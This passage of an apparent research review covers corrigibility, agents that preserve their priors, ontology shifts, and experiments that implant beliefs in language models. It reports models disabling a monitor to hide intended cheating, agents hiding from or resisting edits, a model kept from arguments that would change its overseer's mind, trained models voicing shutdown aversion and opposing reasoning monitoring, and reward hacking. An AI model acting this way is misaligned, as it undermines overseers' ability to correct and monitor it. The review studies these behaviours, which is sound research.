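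Nayebi also proves that the human benefits on average if they reliably stop actions that seem worse than stopping. When the human and the agent have different priors, whether the human benefits on average depends on whose prior is used to calculate the average. For example, switching the caretaker to blue gains 0.8 a day under the installer's prior but loses 2.8 a day under the caretaker's.

If a prior is easy to edit, the wrong person can easily edit it too. Nayebi shows that no algorithm can determine, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate the conditions, but checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

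### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a method for turning almost any goal into one that accepts updates. The agent is first given the ability to refuse any update without losing anything, so it never has a reason to give something up to prevent one in another way. The designers then replace its goal so that it cares only about the immediate reward for each action. That reward is the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent receives it whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

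Suppose the installer plans to change the caretaker's prior to 0.3 tonight, and the caretaker gives each day 1% less weight than the day before. The caretaker can accept the edit, refuse it, or hide from the installer today, which lowers today's payoff by 1. If it powers red forever, it expects a total of 600. If it powers red today and blue from tomorrow, it expects 6 + 99 × 3.2, or about 323.

| Choice today | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
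|---|---|---|
| Power red, refuse edits | 600 | 600 |
| Power red, accept edits | 323 | 600 + δ |
| Power red and hide, refuse edits | 599 | 599 |
| Power red and hide, accept edits | 599 | 599 + δ |

The original caretaker refuses the edit, and would hide if it couldn't refuse. The transformed caretaker powers red and accepts the edit.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't assign value to which goal the agent has, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update. An extended version penalises the agent for creating other agents that wouldn't accept updates. This assumes the designers can say which actions create such agents.

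In one experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. They still tried to cheat about as often, as expected, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place.

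Hudson defines a goal as a reward function and a discount rate, so a change to a prior isn't an update as the proof defines it. As with Holtman's design, the edit to the caretaker's prior has to be rewritten as a change in effective utility. Designers would also have to supply the effective utilities themselves, because a trained agent normally learns to estimate the value of its actions from the rewards it receives, and the caretaker never receives the 10 or the 8.

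Hudson notes that the transformation also doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and recommends making sure that every way of preventing them carries at least a small penalty. The caretaker can cancel an edit in advance by changing its utilities to 20 and 4.57, which loses it nothing by its present prior. The transformed caretaker would be indifferent about doing this, so its designers would have to penalize the change.

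### Deferring to people about priors

All these designs leave the agent with its own prior until someone changes it. When Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that agents tend to preserve their priors, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in a comment building a system that defers to people instead. He argued that designers will need techniques for deferring to people about values anyway, and that the same techniques should work for priors.

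The caretaker example supports treating values and priors together. A caretaker that accepted the installer's values of 10 and 8 but kept its own prior of 0.6 would still power red. It has to defer to the installer on both to make the installer's choice.

Yudkowsky replied that this might amount to "sweeping the same unsolved issues under the rug" of the system's model of people. He gives the example of a designer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates an agent's decisions. The designer gives an AI a broad prior over possible worlds and a utility function that adds up everyone's welfare, both of which seem reasonable. The AI behaves well in training, but once it is powerful, some remote possibility of vast stakes controls what it does. Yudkowsky worries that a system trained to predict what people would approve of could learn similar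 principles and fail in the same way. Christiano answered that he wasn't imagining superintelligent systems, and was just as confident about the approach for existing machine learning.

The caretaker could have a less exotic version of Yudkowsky's problem. Suppose the installer's prior is 0.5, and designers train the caretaker to make the installer's choices. With values of 10 for red and 8 for blue, an agent with a prior of either 0.5 or 0.6 would choose red, so the caretaker could end up with a prior of 0.6 and never make a mistake in training. Then someone improves the blue devices, so that powering them is worth 12 if they feel. The installer now values red at 5 and blue at 6 and would switch to blue, but the caretaker values red at 6 and blue at 4.8 and stays with red.

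Yudkowsky also thought that Christiano was assuming a mature system of correction that would catch such failures. An installer watching the caretaker would notice that it had made the wrong choice. A caretaker that had learned to defer would treat the installer's objection as evidence and switch to blue, while one that had only learned a prior of 0.6 would give up as much as 1.2 a day to keep that prior.

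## Changing world models: what the goal refers to and whose prior fills the gap

The caretaker has always described its world in terms of red devices, blue devices, power and feelings. Real agents replace their world models as they learn, and a better model may contain nothing that matches the terms of the original goal. Even when evidence shows that the new model predicts better, it often can't settle what the goal means in that model, and then something like a prior has to fill the gap.

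### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines programmers who know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. They build an AI to make as much diamond as possible. Its world model represents every atom as an object with a type number and a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon is type 6, and each carbon atom in a diamond bonds to four others, so the utility function counts type-6 objects that bond to exactly four other type-6 objects.

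Then the AI learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects, so the utility function counts no diamonds whatever the AI does. A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and keep making diamonds. According to Arbital, nobody has a general formula for this step. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an agent's world model corresponds to the things its goal refers to.

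Even this easy case has more than one solution. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, including carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A stricter definition would leave carbon-14 out. The AI could learn everything about carbon-14 without finding out which definition is right, because they differ only in what counts as valuable. *Diamond maximizer* compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which would remain open even if people knew exactly how a chimpanzee's brain differs from their own.

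The caretaker's case is slightly different, because there is a fact about which devices feel, while there may be no fact about whether carbon-14 "really" counts. But an AI unsure between two definitions still has to give each some weight, and it can't get those weights from evidence either.

An agent might also never change its ontology. Arbital describes a version of AIXI, the idealised agent in Leike and Hutter's work on bad priors, that considers only universes of indivisible atoms. When its experiments reveal nuclear physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer.

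If the simulation is perfect, no observation can distinguish "nuclear physics" from "a computer simulating nuclear physics". This agent gives nuclear physics a prior of zero. Arbital notes that the agent would behave identically if it believed in nuclear physics but didn't care what happened in a universe with nuclear physics. An agent that gave both hypotheses some probability would have to rely on its prior to weigh them, as the caretaker does.

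### Translating a utility function

One could try to translate the goal automatically. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a method for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets an observation that depends on that state. The programmers have given each state of the old model a utility. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state n, the probability that it corresponds to each old state o. The utility of the new state is then an average:

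U_new(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U_old(o)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map, from old states back to new ones, and checks how well each model can stand in for the other. For example, φ translates the fourth square of the new corridor to the third square of the old one. A step right from there leads to the old corridor's right end, which the second map translates back to the fifth square of the new corridor. The new model also predicts the fifth square, so the maps work here. They work less well from the new corridor's middle square, because the old corridor has no middle square. De Blanc adds up the mismatches for every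 state and action, in both directions, along with any mismatch in what the agent would see. A computer program then searches for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

The program found several solutions that it couldn't improve by small changes. The table gives the best one from ten runs, with the utilities it implies for de Blanc's goal and for the goal of standing on the second square from the left.

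| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal is preserved. The second assigns the middle square a value of one half, and it is hard to say whether that value is right or wrong.

The method works on the squares because they look or behave differently from one another, but the caretaker's hidden states don't. Suppose its new model has two hidden states, X and Y, that never change and never affect an observation, and that X has a probability of 0.6. One translation maps X to "red feels" and Y to "blue feels", and another does the reverse. The states' names can't be used to choose between the translations, since de Blanc requires that labels make no difference. Under either translation,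 each model reproduces the other perfectly, so both translations have a mismatch of zero.

The caretaker keeps powering red under the first translation but switches to blue under the second. Picking the second translation therefore has the same effect as editing the caretaker's prior from 0.6 to 0.4. More data wouldn't help anyone choose between the translations, because they make the same predictions.

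De Blanc's score can still favour one translation for reasons unrelated to evidence. Suppose the old model gives "red feels" a 1% chance of changing to "blue feels" each day and the reverse change a 2% chance, and the new model has the same numbers for X and Y. Then only the first translation has no mismatch. But nobody has observed such a change, so the 1% and the 2% are part of a prior.

### Values about things nobody observes

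People's values are mostly about latent variables, which are quantities in a world model that an agent infers but never directly observes. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people's eyes receive light, but people care about other people, trees and cars. They also care about things they will never check. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system wants the name to be there, even if they would never find out that the engraver had left it off.

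An AI that wants to help a person may predict badly if it uses the person's world model, but its own model may not contain the things the person cares about. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, and it isn't clear what an AI that knows there are no ghosts should do for them. The pointers problem is Wentworth's name for the problem of working out what in the world, if anything, a person's latent variables refer to.

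An AI can't solve this problem just by watching what people choose. In one of Wentworth's cases, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but the person notices it only when the pictures include news reports about it. They rank those worlds low, and the AI concludes that they want genocides kept out of the news. The person's choices depend on their expectations, so the AI sees only their effective utility. It also learns nothing about how much they value the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices affect.

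In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski gives a less exotic example than ghosts. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that understood all these links might have no variable for depression. Someone could still ask it to reduce depression, and it shouldn't do so by convincing people that they are cured.

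Demski suggests that the AI should use estimates that track the latent variable according to the person's own beliefs. A patient can believe that a brilliant psychiatrist judges their depression better than they do, and can trust an AI in the same way. This seems right for depression, but no AI could meet this standard for the question of which devices feel, because an estimate that tracked the answer would itself be evidence, and no evidence can settle that question.

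### The person's prior as well as their utilities

An AI could learn a person's utility function perfectly and still do things the person has good reason to oppose. Demski argues this in *Policy Alignment* (2018) with the example of a plan that looks excellent according to the AI's beliefs and terrible according to the person's, when there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that combines the person's utilities with its own beliefs goes ahead. Demski would prefer an AI that, after seeing evidence e, chooses the action a with the highest value of

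E_person[U | the AI does a after seeing e]

where the expectation uses the person's prior and the person's utilities.

Suppose the installer, whose prior on red is 0.4, gets a new assistant whose prior is 0.6. They agree on every prediction. The assistant could learn what the installer wants in three ways:

| | Worth of red if red feels | Worth of blue if blue feels | Prior on red | Expected utility of red | Expected utility of blue |
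|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The installer | 10 | 8 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Assistant that learns only the utilities | 10 | 8 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Assistant that infers utilities from choices, assuming a shared prior | 6.67 | 12 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Assistant that learns both | 10 | 8 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.8 |

Only the assistant that has learned the installer's utilities correctly, and nothing else, powers red against the installer's wishes. The next assistant is wrong about both the utilities and the prior, but its mistakes cancel out. They would not cancel out on a new task, such as putting a sticker on the devices that feel, where it would put the sticker on red.

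Demski notes that an AI that aims to do what the person expects to be best needs only the product of probability and utility, so it doesn't have to separate them. This avoids much of the difficulty of measuring belief. A designer who separates the two and keeps only the utilities discards the probabilities, which also helped determine the person's choice.

A commenter objected that if an AI knows the winning lottery numbers, it should buy the ticket even if its owner would rather it didn't. Demski replied that an owner who thinks the AI is reliable about lotteries will favour a policy of buying, while an owner who doesn't has no reason to want the ticket. Using the person's prior also doesn't stop the AI from learning, because that prior will respond to evidence and may lead the AI to trust a good forecasting program over the person's own judgment. So the two kinds of AI should often agree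 on most questions. The lottery objection doesn't apply to the question of which devices feel, because the AI knows nothing about it that the installer doesn't.

In a review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy agrees that an AI should use the person's prior, because otherwise the person would have reason to object to running it. She argues that an AI with the same prior and utilities can still do better than the person because it can take different actions and make different observations, including by running programs that the person couldn't. These abilities give it no advantage on a question that no observation can settle.

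Wei Dai raised a more serious difficulty, which is that people may not have a prior worth copying. Dai's own prior might change in many ways if someone solved the right philosophical problems. If probabilities measure how real each possible world is, Dai would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior. Demski's answer is to learn the prior that people would endorse on reflection, not the one they have now. This seems the right aim, but people with different starting points might endorse different priors, and no evidence could decide between them.

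Learning someone's prior also doesn't make an AI indifferent to changes in that prior. Suppose the assistant learns the installer's present prior of 0.4 and commits to serving it. A year later, a philosophical argument persuades the installer to move to 0.6 and switch the power to red. By the prior the assistant learned, switching to red loses 0.8 a day, so the assistant has a reason to keep the argument away from the installer. To avoid this, its designers would have to solve the problem of utility indifference again, by making the assistant serve whatever prior the installer has at the time without giving it a reason to influence that prior.

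### Ways to keep hold of the goal

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes having the agent learn a model first and then computing utility from that model. The designers write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits the specification. This is meant to stop agents from fooling their own sensors. In one example, an agent observes two of three hidden switches and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also fake its own observations, but it doesn't, because that would make its guesses about the third switch less accurate.

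The third switch leaves traces. It copies the first switch one step later, and the second switch copies it one step after that. If a hidden fact leaves no traces, Hibbard's method falls back on the prior, and the agent uses only the most probable model. A caretaker with a prior of 0.45 on red would still narrowly prefer to power red, because it averages over both hypotheses. With the same prior, Hibbard's agent would adopt the model in which blue feels, treat it as certain, and power blue.

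Hibbard gives shorter programs a higher prior, and a variable for feelings makes a program longer without improving its predictions. The best model would therefore probably leave feelings out, and a goal specification that mentions them would match nothing in it. Hibbard accepts that an agent fails or keeps searching when it finds no match, and that a specification amounts to a prior assumption about the environment.

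Demski suggested using Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to attach utilities directly to events such as "people are happier", so that an agent's preferences never refer to basic physics. An agent could then discover quarks without redefining happiness in terms of them. Kosoy agreed that the problem was real but thought this only hinted at a solution, because Demski hadn't said what language describes the events or how their values change as the agent learns. The proposal makes little difference for the caretaker, which still needs a probability for which devices feel if it values the event "a device that feels gets power". If the event it values is instead "red gets power", someone has already put that probability into the value.

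Kosoy would keep a utility function but define it on a coarse model of the world, such as one containing people or carbon atoms. In the approach her review sketches, each hypothesis in the agent's prior describes the world in more detail and includes a map from its detailed states to the coarse ones. A detailed state has the same utility as the coarse state it maps to. A hypothesis about nuclei would therefore specify which nuclei count as carbon. But two hypotheses could share the same physics and have different maps, with only one counting carbon-14 as carbon. They would predict the same observations, so their relative probability would depend only on the agent's prior. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn in such cases.

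Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, changes how hypotheses describe the world. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explains that an ordinary learning agent describes everything from its own point of view. If someone throws a towel over its camera, it can take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black, because "all pixels black" is a simple event from that point of view. A physicalist agent instead describes the universe from outside, looks for places where its own program is running, and expects to see the inputs the program receives there. A law of physics that depends on one camera is very complicated to describe from outside, so the agent gives it a very low prior.

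This is a better prior for questions about towels, and it works even if the supposed change in physics would leave no trace once the towel came off. It doesn't help in the same way with feelings, because "red feels" and "blue feels" are about equally simple from the outside.

The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. If the set allows any probability from 0 to 1 that red feels, the caretaker can guarantee itself an expected utility of about 4.4 a day by powering red at random on 4/9 of days. If the set runs only from 0.5 to 0.7, the caretaker always powers red. The policy now depends on the set as it previously depended on the prior, so the installer could edit the set instead. Kosoy is also unsure whether the physicalist theory can reasonably describe humans.

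### Concepts that any good model must share

Some translations might not need a prior. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever Bob's turns out to be.

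Each agent's latent variable must account for everything the two observables have in common, so that once its value is known, learning one observable gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable can also be worked out from either observable alone. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The second condition is necessary because Bob may use either observable as his latent variable. For Alice's variable to follow from Bob's in both cases, it must follow from each observable separately.

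Temperature is their standard example. You can infer the temperature of a whole gas at equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about one chunk from distant ones. An alien physicist who predicted the behaviour of the chunks as well as we do, and explained what they have in common, would have the information we call temperature.

The theorem also covers cases where the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails is more common, and then does it again. The two batches nearly always agree. Knowing the second result leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can predict Carol's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average.

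By the same measure, the caretaker's "which devices feel" fails badly. With a prior of 0.6, the caretaker starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and no observable removes any of it. Bob could make all the caretaker's predictions without a variable for feelings. Natural latents therefore exclude observationally equivalent cases, as Kosoy's instrumental reward functions do, but for a different reason. Her rule restricts what an agent may value, while this theorem only identifies which concepts are guaranteed to translate, so people can still care about concepts without that guarantee.

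The theorem is more helpful with diamonds. Many samples of carbon show the same chemistry, so any good model should have something that corresponds to it. But samples can also show how many neutrons carbon atoms have, so a good model will probably contain both the wider and the narrower concept of carbon. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Wentworth also says that a good translation method should report an error when nothing in the new model corresponds to the old concept. Such an error would be a useful warning about feelings, but the caretaker would still have to decide where to send the power that day.

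### Would an agent resist a new ontology?

When an agent adopts a new world model, its predictions may change, and so may its interpretation of its goal. Whether this counts as an edit to its prior depends on what the prior already contained.

De Blanc suggests that designers could translate the utility function into many possible ontologies before switching the agent on. Kosoy's maps would serve the same purpose. For such an agent, moving from atoms to nuclei is ordinary learning, and it has no special reason to resist it. But evidence doesn't change the ratio of its weights on translations that predict the same observations, and it will defend those weights as the caretaker defends its 0.6.

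By contrast, the AI that believes only in indivisible atoms gives nuclear physics a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, so its programmers can get it to accept nuclear physics only by editing its prior. The AI would expect this edit to be a disaster because, by its present beliefs, its edited successor would make diamonds inside a simulation, where they are worth nothing.

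An intermediate kind of agent accepts the new predictions but hasn't settled on a translation. When the caretaker moves to the model with X and Y, it loses nothing by reading X as "red feels". The other reading would make it power blue, which loses 2.8 a day by its old prior. It may therefore welcome the new model but still resist that reading.

Arbital recommends that an AI ask its programmers about ambiguous translations instead of averaging over them. But the AI would also have to find "programmers" in its new ontology. A commenter replied that an AI that had learned from experience what a programmer is could presumably learn it again in the new terms. A caretaker can also predict that the installer will choose the translation that favours blue, so it will ask only if it already defers to the installer.

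Humans go through such changes too, and they don't all come out with the same values. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people with very similar values who both object to coercion. Both then improve their world models in the same way, by coming to see the mind as a group of smaller agents that put pressure on one another. One decides that only coercing other people is wrong, while the other decides that it is also wrong to force oneself to do things through guilt. The essay's other examples of big shifts include losing one's belief in God and becoming an illusionist about consciousness, someone who holds that conscious experience, as people usually think of it, is an illusion.

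An agent that cares only about experiences, and becomes convinced that there are none, has nothing left to care about unless it finds a substitute. Not every change in world model has this effect. People didn't stop caring about each other when they learned that they were made of atoms.

A caretaker that became an illusionist could conclude that neither colour feels and stop caring where the power goes. Or it could decide that by "feeling" it had meant something it can check, such as having feedback loops in the wiring or giving reports of pain, so that evidence could now settle the question. Suppose that only the red devices have loops and only the blue ones give reports. The caretaker would then keep powering red if it defined feeling as having loops, but switch to blue if it defined feeling as giving reports. Judged by its old prior, the first definition loses nothing and the second loses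 2.8 a day, so a caretaker that tries to keep its prior has a motive to find the first more convincing.

People don't always trust their own reactions to this kind of discovery. Demski imagines someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, and who learns that there are no ghosts. They might keep their old rules, drop every rule the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which rules they would have come to accept anyway. Before the discovery, they might not want an AI to treat their first reaction as their true values, and might want help thinking it through. An expected-utility maximiser would want such help only if its prior already assigned a high probability to the helper's conclusions being right.

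## Experiments on language models: changing a belief that cannot be checked

A language model doesn't store its prior as a number in a table, so nobody can edit it the way an installer could edit the caretaker's. But researchers can train a model to give a different answer to a question that evidence hasn't settled, and then see what else changes. The question is usually whether the model itself is conscious. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers the direct question of whether AI systems can be conscious intractable for now, partly because scientists have no universally accepted theory of consciousness.

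These experiments can test whether changing what a model says about an unsettled fact also changes its preferences, as an edit can switch the caretaker from red to blue. They can also test whether the model objects to the change, as the caretaker's expected loss of 2.8 a day predicts. Neither result would show that the model maximises expected utility. Training adjusts a huge number of internal settings, so it could change a model's preferences directly, and it is hard to distinguish that from a change of belief by watching behaviour.

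### Training a model to say that it is conscious

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious or having feelings. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained it on 600 short questions and answers in which it claims to be conscious and to have feelings but still describes itself as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples never mention, such as its attitudes to being shut down and to people monitoring its reasoning. Some tests were single questions and others were longer conversations with an automated auditor.

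Unlike the original model, the trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed a wish for lasting memory, a dislike of having its reasoning monitored, and the view that language models deserve moral consideration. The largest shifts were in self-preservation (including shutdown, deletion and changes to its persona), autonomy, and the privacy of its thoughts. Chua and colleagues saw no clear change in its responses about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or about wanting a body.

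The model's actions changed too. In one task, a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a proposal for analysing models' reasoning for safety purposes, and it sometimes added clauses limiting this surveillance. Chua and colleagues don't consider this misaligned, because the colleague had asked for its input and it didn't hide what it was doing.

They also trained comparison models to make other claims about themselves. A model trained to say it ran on a toaster behaved much like the original, so learning to make an odd claim isn't enough to produce the shift. A model trained to say it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one trained to say it was a conscious AI, which counts against the idea that GPT-4.1 had simply started imitating a person.

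Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions after similar training, but less. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which got no extra training, resembled the trained GPT-4.1 on several preferences. The Claude models say they are unsure whether they are conscious, so a model may not need to be confident of its consciousness to have such preferences. But their training differed from GPT-4.1's in many ways, and one of the experimenters suggested that Anthropic may have trained them to have some of their attitudes, such as talking less about autonomy than the trained GPT-4.1 does.

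Most of the tests measured the models' stated preferences, which don't always predict their behavior. The trained GPT-4.1 kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and it acted on those preferences only when invited to. In a test for broader misalignment, it sometimes said it wanted unlimited autonomy, but only with one of ten prompts. The reason it gave was that it wanted to keep helping users.

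A LessWrong commenter also criticised the error bars, which came from only six observations and left out the randomness of the automated auditor. The commenter suggested running the auditor 30 times for each model and preference. The criticism is a good reason not to read much into small differences between preferences, but it matters less for the overall pattern, which appeared in three models.

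### A change of belief, values or role

A model's stated preferences could shift like this even if its values stayed the same. Suppose a model thinks that deleting a conscious AI is bad, with a utility of −10, and that deleting an unconscious one doesn't matter. If it thinks there is a 0.05 probability that it is conscious, its effective utility for being deleted is −0.5. If training raises that probability to 0.9, its effective utility falls to −9.

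Another commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* ran a quick test of this idea. The commenter asked the original GPT-4.1 to rate how good or bad it would be to treat a "conscious AI" in each of 20 ways. It rated deleting the AI's weights −4, granting it moral consideration +5 and red-teaming it 0. These ratings correlated at 0.77 with the trained model's results. The commenter concluded that the trained model had mostly kept GPT-4.1's old preferences and applied them to itself once it believed it was conscious.

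If so, the training worked much like a prior edit. However, the commenter used only one prompt and one answer, and a correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. One of the experimenters replied that models trained in the same way don't all develop the same preferences. The commenter answered that models also differ in how they think people should treat conscious AIs, and that Claude had given somewhat different ratings. This seems right, because the same change of belief should affect models with different values differently.

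Alternatively, the trained model may be playing the part of a conscious AI, which it could have learned from fiction. When Chua and colleagues told the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences moved in generally the same directions as after training, and much further. So the model can produce these preferences as a role, though that doesn't show that the trained version is acting. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *LLMs Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that suppressing internal features associated with role-play and deception made a model report experiences more often. If such reports were only an act, we would expect them to become less frequent, but this result concerns reports of experience, not preferences about shutdown.

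A model can also start resisting shutdown without learning to say anything about consciousness. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The search found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets correctly predicted a behaviour the data would cause in only 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A new reluctance to be shut down is therefore weak evidence that a model has a new belief about itself. The toaster comparison and the commenter's ratings are better evidence because they connect the shift to what the model claimed.

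Changing a model's preferences may also change its beliefs. One of the experimenters suggested training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and seeing whether it then claims to be conscious. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a similar experiment on beliefs about self-worth, connection and competence. Models trained on reactions that reflect low self-worth expected negative treatment more often than those trained on reactions that reflect high self-worth. The difference was 10 to 12 percentage points in all five sets of training runs, which covered three small models. Training aimed at either a language model's beliefs or its values may therefore change both, whereas an installer can change the caretaker's prior without changing its values.

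### Weakening the denial

Developers train models not to claim consciousness, so researchers can also study what happens when this training has less effect. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, did this with three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. In one condition they suppressed the internal effect of safety training in general, and in another they steered the models' internal activity towards claiming consciousness. The models then rated, from 0 to 10, how much of a mind various things have. The researchers compared some of these ratings with a survey of 500 people in the United States.

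| Rated mind of | Original models | Safety training suppressed | Steered towards claiming consciousness | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

The steering was meant to change what the models said about themselves, but it also changed their ratings of animals and machines. It made them more inclined to believe in God and an afterlife, and moved their answers to survey questions about values, hope and happiness closer to those of the American public. Their ability to reason about other people's mental states didn't change significantly, so the steering hadn't just disrupted the models generally. An installer who wanted to change only a model's answer about its own consciousness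 would probably change much else too.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the models' claims about themselves caused the other shifts. In every condition, the models rated their own minds about the same as chatbots' minds, so the steering may have changed a general view about AI. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), an earlier report by the same team, describes the lower ratings for animals and other non-human things as incidental, since safety training is meant to suppress only potentially harmful claims about minds, such as a model's claim to be conscious.

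Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (*When AI Says It Feels*, 2026) used rewards to encourage five small models to express feelings and a sense of self. They wrote 100 questions on subjects such as fear of death and resistance to change, trained the models on 90 of them, and had each model grade its own answers. For comparison, they rewarded other copies for the opposite behaviour. The models that learned to express feelings did worse than these copies on a test of truthfulness but were better at avoiding flattery when a question invited it. The rewards covered self-preservation directly, so this experiment can't show whether a wish to survive follows from a claim to have feelings.

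### How deep an implanted belief goes

The best-studied way to give a model a new belief is synthetic document finetuning. Researchers have one model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true, and then train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 documents per claim to implant 24 false claims in a Llama model, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it defended it when challenged, and whether its internal activity when processing the claim resembled its activity when processing true statements.

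Most of the beliefs survived when the model debated another model and when it was told that its recent training had included something false. Putting a claim in the prompt was much less effective than training, because the model used the claim but often gave it up when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile even after training. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

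The most durable beliefs were about events after the model's training data ended, which nothing it had learned could contradict. In the strictest test, Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell false statements from true ones using the model's internal activity. The classifiers missed all the false claims about these later events and three of the five about earlier events, but caught most of the less plausible claims.

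This suggests that beliefs hold up better when the model can't check them. But people could check these events in a newspaper, and Slocum and colleagues didn't test moral beliefs or claims that are uncheckable in principle. The question of whether a model is conscious also differs from these events, because training has already given models such as GPT-4.1 an answer to it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that a lack of contrary knowledge can also make it harder to get a model to believe a false statement. They trained one model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. After training on 10,000 facts, it acted on new false statements without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. But in every test on events after its training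 data ended, it did worse than a model trained on documents about that event. It knew nothing else about these events, so it tended to say the information came from the prompt.

A model may defend an implanted belief in conversation even though the belief doesn't affect its later learning as expected. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with a belief about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. Models that learn to reward hack in training often become misaligned in other ways, but a prompt that describes reward hacking as acceptable during that training can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

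The model accepted this view, defended it in debate, and judged its own reward hacking more favourably. But when it was then rewarded for hacking coding tests, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally, did work as intended, and a model trained on them gave consequentialist reasons much more often after learning to reward hack.

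Jose and Stastny conclude that this amount of document training can create new associations but can't reliably override strong existing ones, such as the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. They tested only one model in one training environment, and more documents might work better. Still, this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to edit a model's beliefs, because the edited model could give the desired answer every time it is asked and still not respond to further training as they expect.

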